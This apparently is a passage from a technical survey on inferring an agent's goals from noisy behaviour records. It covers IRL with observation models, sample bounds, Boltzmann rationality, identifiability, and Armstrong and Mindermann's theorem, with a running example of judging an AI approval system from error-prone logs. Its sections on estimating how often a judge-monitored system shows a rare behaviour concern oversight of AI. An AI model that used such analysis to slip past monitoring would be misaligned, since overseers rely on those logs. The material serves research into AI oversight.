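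| Measurement error | Error of the estimate | Records needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | N^(−2/5) | 6 times as many |
| Double exponential (sharply peaked) | N^(−2/9) | 23 times as many |
| Gaussian | 1/ln N | N² |

With Gaussian errors, an observer who has a thousand records needs a million to halve the error and a trillion to halve it again.

These are worst-case rates, and an observer who can assume more about the distribution may do much better. The number of records needed also depends on the question. Gaussian errors average out, so the observer can estimate the average credit limit with an error that shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√N. If two possible goals predict different averages, noise raises the number of records needed to distinguish them by only a constant factor.

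Conventions can depend on finer detail. Suppose the system rounds every limit to a multiple of $100, and the observer wants to distinguish this from a smooth spread of limits. Without measurement error, a handful of records is enough. With it, the regular spacing appears in the records only as a wave, which the error shrinks by a factor of exp(2π²σ²/d²), where d is the spacing. Detecting that wave takes on the order of exp(4π²σ²/d²) records. This is about 20,000 for σ = $50 and about 10¹⁷ for σ = $100, so in the second case the convention is undetectable in practice, though still identifiable in theory. Here noise does change how the number of records needed grows, but that number grows with the size of the error relative to the detail, not with the number of features.

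### Inverse reinforcement learning with an observation model

IRL programs usually treat the recorded behavior as accurate. Some instead include an observation model, which gives the probability Pr(o | s, a) of each record o when the agent takes action a in situation s. This model has the same role as the table M.

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, gave a robot the task of slipping past a second robot on patrol. The intruder hides where it mostly cannot see the patroller but can hear it. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading says nothing about the direction of travel. The program therefore fits a curve to the readings within each time step. It assumes that the patroller's reward is a weighted sum of two features, moving forward and turning around, and it estimates the weights in a loop:

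1. It starts with random weights and computes the policy that follows from them.
2. It considers the paths that the patroller might have taken. Each path gets a weight that depends on how well it explains the sounds and how likely the patroller would be to take it under the current policy. The program then averages the features over all paths.
3. It looks for new reward weights that reproduce these averages, computes the new policy, and returns to step 2 until the averages settle.

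Since there are too many paths to list, the program works with a random sample of them.

Shahryari and Doshi compared this with a simpler method, which picks the most likely situation and action for each time step separately and then runs ordinary IRL on the result. It is faster but ignores which moves can follow one another. In simulations, the full method did better as the noise increased. In trials with physical robots, the intruder had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach its goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the full method, in 4 of 10 with the simpler one, and in 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. The difference between 7 and 4 is weak evidence that the full method is better, since two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction almost one time in five.

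The loop can be slow and can settle on a solution that is only the best among its neighbors. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, replace it with a direct search for the most probable reward function. For a reward function R, the probability of the records o₁, …, o_T is the sum, over every possible path, of

Pr(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁; R) Pr(o₁ | s₁, a₁) × Pr(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂; R) Pr(o₂ | s₂, a₂) × …

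The factors π represent the agent's choices, which Suresh and Doshi model with the Boltzmann-rational formula. The factors Pr(o | s, a) represent the recording errors, so decision noise and recording noise enter the calculation separately. Where something blocks the camera, the program also sums over the records the camera might have made. It multiplies the result by a prior probability for R and adjusts the reward weights step by step to increase the product.

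They first tested the method on a simulated fugitive crossing a 4 × 4 grid while being watched by a drone. The new method's results worsened as the rate of recording errors rose from 20 to 45 percent, but they remained much better than those of an older method based on a loop like the one above. The second test used a real robot arm, which had to learn to sort blemished onions from good ones by watching a person. The researchers estimated that the camera and its image-recognition software misread the scene about 30 percent of the time. From 12 recorded demonstrations, the program learned a policy that the arm applied to 50 artificial onions.

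| | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the conveyor | 7 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned. Suresh and Doshi gave the older method the same observation model to make the comparison fair. The result therefore supports their search method but does not measure how much the observation model contributes.

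*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring that. A simulated agent made 20 trips across a 5 × 5 grid to one of its corners, and each time step produced 40 unlabeled observations, split equally among the agent and each irrelevant object. A program that attributed every observation to the agent made no errors when there were no irrelevant objects, but quickly got worse as more were added. A program given the true observation model performed very well with up to six irrelevant objects, when only one observation in seven came from the agent.

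The three papers come from overlapping groups of researchers, and all score a learned reward function by how well the policy it produces performs under the true reward function. Very different reward functions can produce the same policy, so a good score does not mean that the program found the agent's own reward function.

### Bounds for error-free records

None of these experiments shows how the number of records must grow with the size of the problem. Theoretical results do, but they assume error-free records. Metelli and colleagues consider an observer who can choose any situation and action, see what happens next, and see what the agent would have done in that situation. The observer wants to estimate the whole set of compatible reward functions to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ. With S situations, A actions and H time steps, every method needs at least on the order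 of

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples in the worst case. Sampling everything equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum. If the environment works the same way at every time step, H² replaces H³.

Other results cover different tasks. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) show in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who wants only one reward function that produces the right policy needs at least on the order of S log S samples. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) show in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that an observer can also learn from records collected in advance. The number of records and the running time are polynomial in S, A and H if the records cover the relevant situations well enough. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) derive error bounds for situations and actions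 that vary continuously in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*.

Without a correction, such a method can give worse answers as noisy records accumulate. The methods of Metelli and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues treat every recorded action as one the agent considers optimal. If the judge flips one entry in ten, the action the agent never takes has a 99.5 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 records of the same situation. In the long run, both actions appear in the records of every situation, so the method's answer is that the agent is always indifferent between them.

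Correcting for recording errors takes few observations per situation if the agent always takes the same action in the same situation. Without noise, the observer needs to look at each situation only once. With two possible actions and η = 0.1, the observer can look several times and choose the action recorded most often. For 1,000 situations, 17 looks at each are enough to get the entire policy right with at least 97 percent probability, and for a million situations, 29 are enough. The number of looks needed per situation grows only logarithmically with the number of situations.

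In the bound of Metelli and colleagues, most of the samples are needed to learn how the environment responds to actions. For 1,000 situations, two actions, 12 time steps and an accuracy of 0.1 on a reward scale from −1 to 1, their lower bound is about 11 million samples in the worst case, even if the environment works the same way at every step. Flipped action records raise the number of observations needed to learn the policy from 1,000 to 17,000, which is negligible by comparison. If the errors also affect the recorded situations, the observer must also correct the estimates of how the environment works, which raises the 11 million figure too.

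## Randomness in the agent's own choices

Recording errors obscure what an agent did, but inconsistency in the agent's own choices can reveal more about its goals. How often it picks a worse option may depend on how much worse that option is. A perfect optimizer never picks the worse option, so its choices don't reveal the size of the difference.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the agent in situation s takes action a with probability

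π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimizer. Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum, so

ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

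The observer can estimate the left side, called the log-odds, by counting the agent's choices. If the agent picks a 73 percent of the time and b 27 percent, the log-odds are about 1, so a is worth about 1/β more than b. With a 95/5 split, the difference is about 3/β. A perfect optimizer would pick a every time in both cases.

Suppose the approval system chooses this way with β = 1, and the judge makes no errors. An error-free log of a perfectly consistent system could not show whether a verified identity or a manager's sign-off counts for more. Now the approval rates differ:

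| Request | Identity 3, sign-off 2 | Identity 2, sign-off 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity only | 95% | 88% |
| Sign-off only | 88% | 95% |
| Customer data, verified identity | 27% | 12% |
| Customer data, sign-off | 12% | 27% |
| Customer data, both credentials | 73% | 73% |

About 55 customer-data requests with each single credential are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. In the parity version, a system that gains 1 from a correct approval makes the wrong choice 27 percent of the time, while one that gains 100 almost never does.

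### Which rewards fit one random policy

Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximizes its discounted rewards plus λ times the entropy of its choice at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions, so this agent gives up some reward to vary its actions. Its best policy follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that the values also include future entropy bonuses.

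Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces that policy with v as the long-run values:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. With 10 situations and 4 actions, a perfect optimizer's policy left 10 long-run values and 30 shortfalls open. The random policy fixes the shortfalls and leaves only the 10 values.

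The observer still cannot separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. Setting every v(s) to zero gives r = λ ln π, which treats the agent as if it cared only about the next reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that one restriction per situation, such as a known reward for one action, leaves as many unknown rewards as the policy has independent probabilities. The answer is then unique, but it will be wrong if the restriction is wrong.

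Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion using equivalence classes. If β is known, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next situations that leave each action's expected reward unchanged. These changes preserve the optimal policy, so each Boltzmann class lies inside an optimal-policy class. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that the changes also preserve the agent's ranking of all policies in that environment.

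| | Perfect optimizer | Boltzmann-rational agent, β known |
|---|---|---|
| Left open with 10 situations and 4 actions | 10 values and 30 shortfalls | 10 values |
| Situations that a long record covers | Those its best policy visits | All that it can reach |
| What the whole policy determines | The best policies | The ranking of all policies |

The extra information does not solve the problem of changed environments. On the slippery grid, a Boltzmann-rational agent would also behave identically under the two rewards, so the observer still couldn't predict which way it would head once the grid stopped being slippery.

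Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C. If their choices follow the Boltzmann formula, those choices can show whether they would prefer B for certain or an even chance of A or C, which a flawless ranking can't show. For example, if they choose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 95 percent of the time, the gaps in value are about 1/β and 3/β. B is therefore worth more than the average of A and C, so the person should prefer B for certain. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

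### Two discount factors or two environments

A second policy for the same reward can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. In the three-situation trip, one reward function gave 0 for reaching the halfway point and 2 for leaving it, and the other gave 18 and −18. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0.8 more than the direct trip under both reward functions, so the agent takes it 69 percent of the time in either case. With γ = 0.95, the agent takes it 71 percent of the time under the first reward function and 48 percent under the second.

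The observer doesn't need to have these two candidates in mind. Let d be the reward for the direct trip, h₁ the reward for reaching the halfway point and h₂ the reward for leaving it. The log-odds at the two discount factors give two equations:

h₁ + 0.9 h₂ − d = 0.8
h₁ + 0.95 h₂ − d = 0.9

Subtracting one from the other gives h₂ = 2, so d − h₁ = 1. The observer still can't find d and h₁ separately, because the agent must take one of these two actions at the start and never returns there.

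Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two entropy-regularized agents with the same reward but different discount factors or environments reveal that reward up to a single added constant, provided the two decision problems differ enough. The exact condition is that the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for every situation and action only if w₁ or w₂ is constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a check on the rank of a matrix. If only the discount factor differs, the observer subtracts each action's table of transition probabilities from that of one reference action and stacks the results. With S situations, the stacked matrix must have rank S − 1. The three-situation trip fails this test because the agent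 has a choice only at the start.

In some environments, observing any number of agents is not enough to fully identify their goals. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens whenever part of the situation, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what the agent does. If an agent gets a bonus on rainy days, the bonus raises the value of every action equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

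Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test with 10 situations, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards. Using the exact policy for γ = 0.95, they found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true ones. When they added the exact policy for γ = 0.25, the errors fell to about a tenth of their previous size. With estimated policies, the accuracy would also depend on how close the equations are to being redundant, because small errors in nearly redundant equations can cause large errors in the solution.

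### The scale of the reward and β

All these results assume that β is known. Behavior depends only on the product of β and the values, so weights of 3, 2 and −4 with β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as weights of 6, 4 and −8 with β = 0.5. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in two-player games, where a very consistent player with little at stake looks just like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

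The observer can fix the overall size of the reward by convention and still learn the relative weights. Virk and colleagues simulated games with 20 actions per player and a reward made up of eight features, and set the overall size in their program to between 0.1 and 10 times its true value. The error in the relative weights stayed low across this range. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies, but that any other departure from the Boltzmann model can change it.

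The scale does matter for comparing agents. If one system approves verified requests more consistently than another, it may give more weight to identity or just have a higher β. For a language model that answers with a single token (a word or part of a word), the operator controls part of β through the sampling temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and turns a 73/27 split into 88/12 without changing the model's goals.

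If β differs between situations, the observer can't compare the gaps in value between actions across situations, in addition to not knowing the overall scale. Suppose the approval system is more careful with some requests than with others. It approves 95 percent of requests with only a verified identity and 88 percent of those with only a sign-off. These rates fit weights of 3 and 2 with β = 1 for both groups. They also fit weights of 2 and 3 if β is 1.5 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. With two actions, the observer can tell only which one is better in each situation. With more actions, the observer can also identify the relative sizes of the gaps within each situation.

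Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who fits a Boltzmann model to the agent's behavior still gets a reward function with the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

### Biases that make behavior more informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much an observer can learn from agents that depart from perfect choice in different ways. The study used 20 random environments, each with 10 situations and two actions. Three situations carried rewards, each of four possible sizes, so there were 64 possible reward functions. Simulated agents produced records of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer knew exactly how each agent made its choices and calculated the probability of every reward function from the record. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the observer gave to the true reward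 function. An observer who gives all 64 functions equal probability scores 4.16, and one who is certain of the true function scores 0.

Chan and colleagues tested eight departures from perfect optimization. With 30 steps, all but one, a distorted perception of gains and losses, led to better scores than perfect optimization. They compared each departure at its best setting, and many other settings made the inference worse. Boltzmann choice with β = 10 came third, behind two systematic biases, overestimating the chance of good outcomes and misjudging how much control one has over events. Randomness is therefore not needed to improve the inference, as long as the agent's behavior varies more with its reward.

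A simulated driving task shows this without any random choices. A driver wants to merge between two cars, and the observer has to work out which of four possible weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. Guessing scores 1.386.

| Driver plans ahead | Observer's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 |

Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way however much they care about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing about that preference. But drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead go off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed.

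Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage of Boltzmann choice can be arbitrarily large. In their proof, one action earns a whole number θ between 1 and some maximum, and the other earns 0. A perfect optimizer always takes the first action, so its behavior contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. But the proof assumes that the observer knows this probability exactly. With β = 1, the agent takes the worse action about 45 times in a million if θ = 10 and 17 times in a million if θ = 11. An observer would need roughly 200,000 records to tell these rates apart.

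### Decisions under uncertainty

An agent that is unsure about the facts can also reveal how strong its preferences are without choosing randomly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. A doctor who minimizes expected loss treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

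The observer sees which patients the doctor treats and knows each patient's probability of a heart attack. The value of c must lie between the highest probability the doctor left untreated and the lowest probability the doctor treated. To find c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients with probabilities close to c are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear-cut, the doctor treats exactly those patients who are having heart attacks, whatever c is, and no number of decisions reveals it.

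The same idea shows which of the two credentials has more weight. Suppose a customer-data request has a sign-off, and the identity check is genuine with probability q. For a perfectly consistent system with weights of 3 for identity and 2 for the sign-off, the expected total is 3q + 2 − 4, so it approves if q is above 2/3. With the weights swapped, it approves if q is above 1/2. A single error-free entry for a request with q = 0.6 distinguishes the two systems, because only the second would approve it.

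Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who ignore some of the data. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula applies, using probabilities based on those two measurements. If the observer must also work out what the doctor ignores, the number of decisions the observer needs to see can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the result needs a further technical condition. In every case, the observer has to know the probabilities the doctor should be acting on, and in practice observers rarely do.

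### When the observer has the wrong model

The advantage of decision noise depends on the observer knowing how the errors relate to the values. Suppose the approval system makes the wrong choice one time in ten, regardless of how much is at stake. Every split is then 90/10, and the log shows only which option is better. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would conclude that every decision matters equally, with a value difference of ln 9, or about 2.2.

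The behavior alone may not expose this mistake. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so an observer who allows any reward function will always find one that fits. The model becomes testable if the observer assumes the reward is a weighted sum. If a verified identity and a sign-off each add 2.2 points, the system should approve 99 percent of requests with both, and a rate of 90 percent would show that something is wrong.

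Chan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer treats every agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The observer's scores became much worse, and for some biases it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to take a larger one into account. The observer wrongly concludes that the two rewards are similar in size. But a roughly correct model was often good enough. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice.

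The observer also needs the right discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong one can lead the observer to infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies, but they presumed that a small error would do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that this is not guaranteed, however small the error.

### Recording errors on top of random choices

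Errors a judge makes when recording the system's choices carry no information about its goal, since a judge that flips one entry in ten does so whether the system stands to gain 1 or 100. If the observer doesn't correct for these flips, even a perfect optimizer appears to choose somewhat randomly, and no value difference can look larger than 2.2/β.

An observer who knows the error rate can correct for it without losing the information in the agent's choices, but may need far more records. The table gives the number of records needed to measure a value difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, when β is known and there are two options.

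| β | Agent picks the better option | Records, accurate log | Records, one entry in ten flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 870 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 | 650 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 68 million |

With an accurate log, a moderately inconsistent agent is the easiest to measure. If β is too low, the choices are nearly all chance, and if it is too high, the agent almost never picks the worse option. For a very consistent agent, the number of records needed grows roughly like exp(β) in an accurate log, because the observer must wait for the agent's rare mistakes. In the noisy log it grows roughly like exp(2β), because the judge's mistakes far outnumber the agent's. When β is 1 or less, the judge's errors less than double the number of records needed.

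## Telling mistakes from goals when the noise is unknown

Correcting for recording errors requires the error rate, and a small doubt about that rate can make the correction worthless. Take again the behavior that occurs in 0.1 percent of records and the judge that catches every real case but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. In the long run the judge flags

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01099,

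or 1.099 percent, of all records. Now suppose the observer knows only that the false-alarm rate lies between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. If the behavior never occurred and the false-alarm rate were 1.099 percent, the judge would flag exactly as many records. If the false-alarm rate were 0.9 percent, the same log would mean that the behavior occurs in 0.2 percent of records. The log fits every frequency in between, so no number of further records can establish that the behavior occurs at all. The observer would have to measure the judge instead. For the excess to reach two standard errors, that takes about 85,000 records known to be harmless and a log of the same length.

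An observer who doesn't know the error rate may also confuse recording noise with decision noise. If the log shows that a system picked the better of two options 73 percent of the time, every row of this table fits:

| Judge's error rate η | How often the system picks the better option | Value difference, if the system is Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1/β |
| 10% | 79% | 1.3/β |
| 20% | 88% | 2.0/β |
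| 25% | 96% | 3.2/β |
| 27% | 100% | No upper limit |

High-stakes choices can separate these cases. With ten times as much at stake, a Boltzmann-rational system from the first row would pick the worse option only about once in 22,000 choices, and systems from the other rows would do so even less often. Nearly all the errors in the log would therefore be the judge's. If the log still records the better option 73 percent of the time, the judge's errors account for all of the apparent randomness. If it records the better option 90 percent of the time, η is about 0.1.

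This works only if the judge errs equally often at high and low stakes and the system's own mistakes disappear as the stakes rise. A system that chooses wrongly one time in ten regardless of the stakes would also produce a log with 90 percent correct choices. The observer must also know which choices matter most to the system, which means already knowing part of its goal.

### A planner for every goal

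So the observer has to assume something about how the agent turns its goal into actions in order to use high-stakes choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn from behavior without any such assumption.

A planner p links an agent's goal to its behavior. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), so it includes the agent's skill, biases and habitual mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

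Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy exactly. The observer can already predict every action, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. The problem they describe therefore exists even without noise, and cleaner records would not solve it.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner returns π when given that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π no matter which reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore rules out no goal. Observing the agent in more environments need not help, because the same construction works in each one. The results about two discount factors or two environments avoid this conclusion by fixing the planner in advance.

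The ambiguity is a serious problem for an observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function that fits the evidence gives that policy a loss at least half as large as the greatest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

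The theorem allows every conceivable planner, and most of them are absurd. Scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. They describe three planner-reward pairs that explain any policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the approval system |
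|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns π | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and just follows its rule |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | It wants to do anything else, and always fails |

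None of these is a useful account of what the system is aiming at, but all of them are simple:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that explains the policy. One more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns it into a program for the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that explains it.
2. A few more short instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for any pair in the table.
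3. Each pair in the table is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation there is.

A similar argument applies to an explanation that people would find reasonable. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before planning, the behavior stays the same. For example, if weights of 3, 2 and −4 with a planner that picks the best action explain the approval log, so do weights of −3, −2 and 4 with a planner that picks the worst. An instruction to find the smallest number is no longer than an instruction to find the largest, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its exact opposite.

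The last part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the ones in the table. They support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to state how strong this effect is for each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In a study of a puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument. An explanation that labels each choice as rational or mistaken thus contains many details that the policy itself does not seem to supply.

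### Objections to the simplicity argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claims to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. They also concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, but a language that needed a long program to reverse a sign would be hard to defend.

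Another measure of simplicity counts running time as well as length. By this measure, the second pair in the table looks inefficient, because its planner has to consult the policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the first pair doesn't need this extra computation, and that the others avoid it if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another pair elsewhere.

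The conjecture is easier to attack than the reversal. A very complex explanation can still be the shortest way to generate a very complex policy, particularly if the agent really does compute its behavior from a goal. Simplicity also seems to work in physics, even though a law that lists every event would fit the history of the universe equally well. But a physicist who has the wrong law will eventually make a wrong prediction, whereas every pair that explains the full policy predicts the same behavior. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed goal is still as simple as the original.

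People constantly judge what others want and which of their actions are mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore do not conclude that goal inference is hopeless. They infer that people share assumptions about likely goals and sensible reasoning that did not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer goals.

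In one of its examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. These goals are exact opposites, but either could explain the call. Someone who could read the program behind Alice's decision might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, but only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. Observers can often inspect an AI system's internals, but the variables inside a trained network have no names.

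*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the theorem and learns the link between goals and behavior from cases with known rewards. Economists use known rewards in a similar way. According to Rawat and Rust, choices do not generally determine both an agent's preferences and its beliefs, but a known reward makes it easier to infer the beliefs. For example, the reward for a tennis player who is serving is presumably 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Using known rewards this way assumes that the agent plans in the same way when its reward is unknown. Learning planners from data is also hard in practice. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant difficulties. For AI systems, cases with known rewards are also hard to find, because a system trained on a reward may not adopt it as its goal.

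### Goal inference with unlimited data

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question about their goals. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it far from solved.

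Christiano argues that the purpose of inferring an expert's goal is to let a machine do better than the expert. A perfectly accurate model of the expert's behavior only allows the machine to imitate it. To improve on it, the machine needs to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes. Ordinary machine learning cannot supply this information, because it selects models by their accuracy, and the most accurate model reproduces every mistake. Christiano therefore regards the model of the errors as the main part of the problem. He allows that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

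An observer of an AI system faces the same difficulty when predicting how a more capable successor will behave. Arghal and colleagues' language model may have picked up the useless key because of a planning mistake or because it had a minor goal of collecting keys. A better planner with the same goals would ignore the key in the first case and collect keys more efficiently in the second, and a perfect record of the current model's behavior would not show which to expect.

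### What response times add

Economists study a version of this problem with only two options and random noise. In their standard model, the difference in value between options x and y varies from one occasion to the next. Its average is the agent's real preference, u(x) − u(y), and the agent picks x whenever the difference is positive. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) restate the result that, without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference at all. They describe this result as well known to specialists but rarely mentioned. It holds because a choice frequency shows how often the difference is positive, which does not determine whether the average difference is positive.

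Most researchers assume that the noise is symmetric, so that the option an agent picks more often is the one it prefers. A counterexample in the paper offers a person either 1 unit of money for certain or a 1 in 20 chance of winning 20 units. The person's attitude to risk varies between choices and is described by a parameter α, spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The certain payment is always worth 1 to them, and the lottery is worth 20^α/20. They pick the lottery whenever α is above 1, which happens 40 percent of the time, so an observer who assumes symmetric noise infers that they prefer the certain payment. But the lottery's value ranges from 0.83 below that of the certain payment to 2.3 above it, and on average is about 0.05 higher.

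Response times can expose the asymmetry. Psychologists have found many times that people decide faster when the options are further apart, even when they only have to say which of two numbers is larger. If this holds for the agent, fast choices come from large differences in value and slow choices from small ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y if

F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_x(t) for every time t,

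where p is the probability of choosing x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) are the shares of x-choices and y-choices that the agent makes within time t. In other words, if one counts the choices from the fastest to the slowest, x must never fall behind. The observer does not need to know the exact relation between speed and value.

In the lottery example, the fastest fifth of all choices are for the lottery, because only the lottery is ever ahead by more than 0.83. Once all the choices are counted, however, 60 percent are for the certain payment. Neither option leads throughout the count, so the criterion is inconclusive and the observer avoids the mistake.

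Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the criterion also recovers every preference correctly when the usual assumption of symmetric noise holds, as in Boltzmann choice between two options. It also works when the judge's error rate is unknown, as long as the judge flips entries with the same probability η at every response time. Such errors shrink x's lead at each point in the count by a factor of 1 − 2η but don't change its sign.

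Response times can also reveal preferences between options that the agent never had to compare. Suppose an agent usually prefers z to both x and y, but decides slowly between z and x and quickly between z and y. Then x must be closer to z in value, so x is better than y. When choices are random, the observer needs a precise definition of "slowly". Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, for symmetric noise, the right measure is the time within which the agent makes a share (1 − p)/p of its z-choices, where p is the probability that it picks z, rather than the average or median time.

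None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the link between speed and value is an assumption about the planner. Its advantage is that researchers can test it on questions with known answers. It would need separate testing for language models, because a model takes about the same time to compute each token however close the decision is. The length of the model's written reasoning might replace response time, but only if closer decisions reliably lead to longer reasoning.

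### What a wrong noise model does

In practice, observers choose a noise model and hope it is close enough. Suppose the approval system is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It gives 2 points for each of two credentials and subtracts 5 for a risk warning. The judge flips one entry in ten, but the observer treats the log as accurate and estimates the points from requests with only one of these features.

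| | True points | Recorded approval rate | Points the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential | 2 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Risk warning | −5 | 11% | −2.1 |
| Both credentials and a risk warning | −1 | Not yet observed | 0.7 |

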